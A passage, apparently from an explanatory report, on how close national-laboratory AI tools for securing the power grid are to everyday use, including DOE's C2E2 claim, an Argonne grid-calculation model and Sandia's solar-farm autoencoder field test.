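In September, the Department of Energy wrote that C2E2 "is enabling utility operators to secure the grid", but it named no operator, and Fragkos still hoped to test C2E2 with a utility. The Department therefore seems to have been describing what the tool is meant to do.

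Other AI from the national laboratories may be closer to use. At a conference in November, Duane Verner of Argonne National Laboratory said that a new AI model from Argonne and other laboratories had done grid calculations 4,000 times faster in demonstration projects than most utilities can. MeriTalk does not connect the model with AI-FORTS, and the model seems mainly meant to analyze many possible states of the grid, not to detect attacks. Of the tools related to AI-FORTS, the autoencoder that Sandia installed at the New Mexico solar farm has come closest to everyday use, but that was a field test that began before Sandia announced its AI-FORTS awards.
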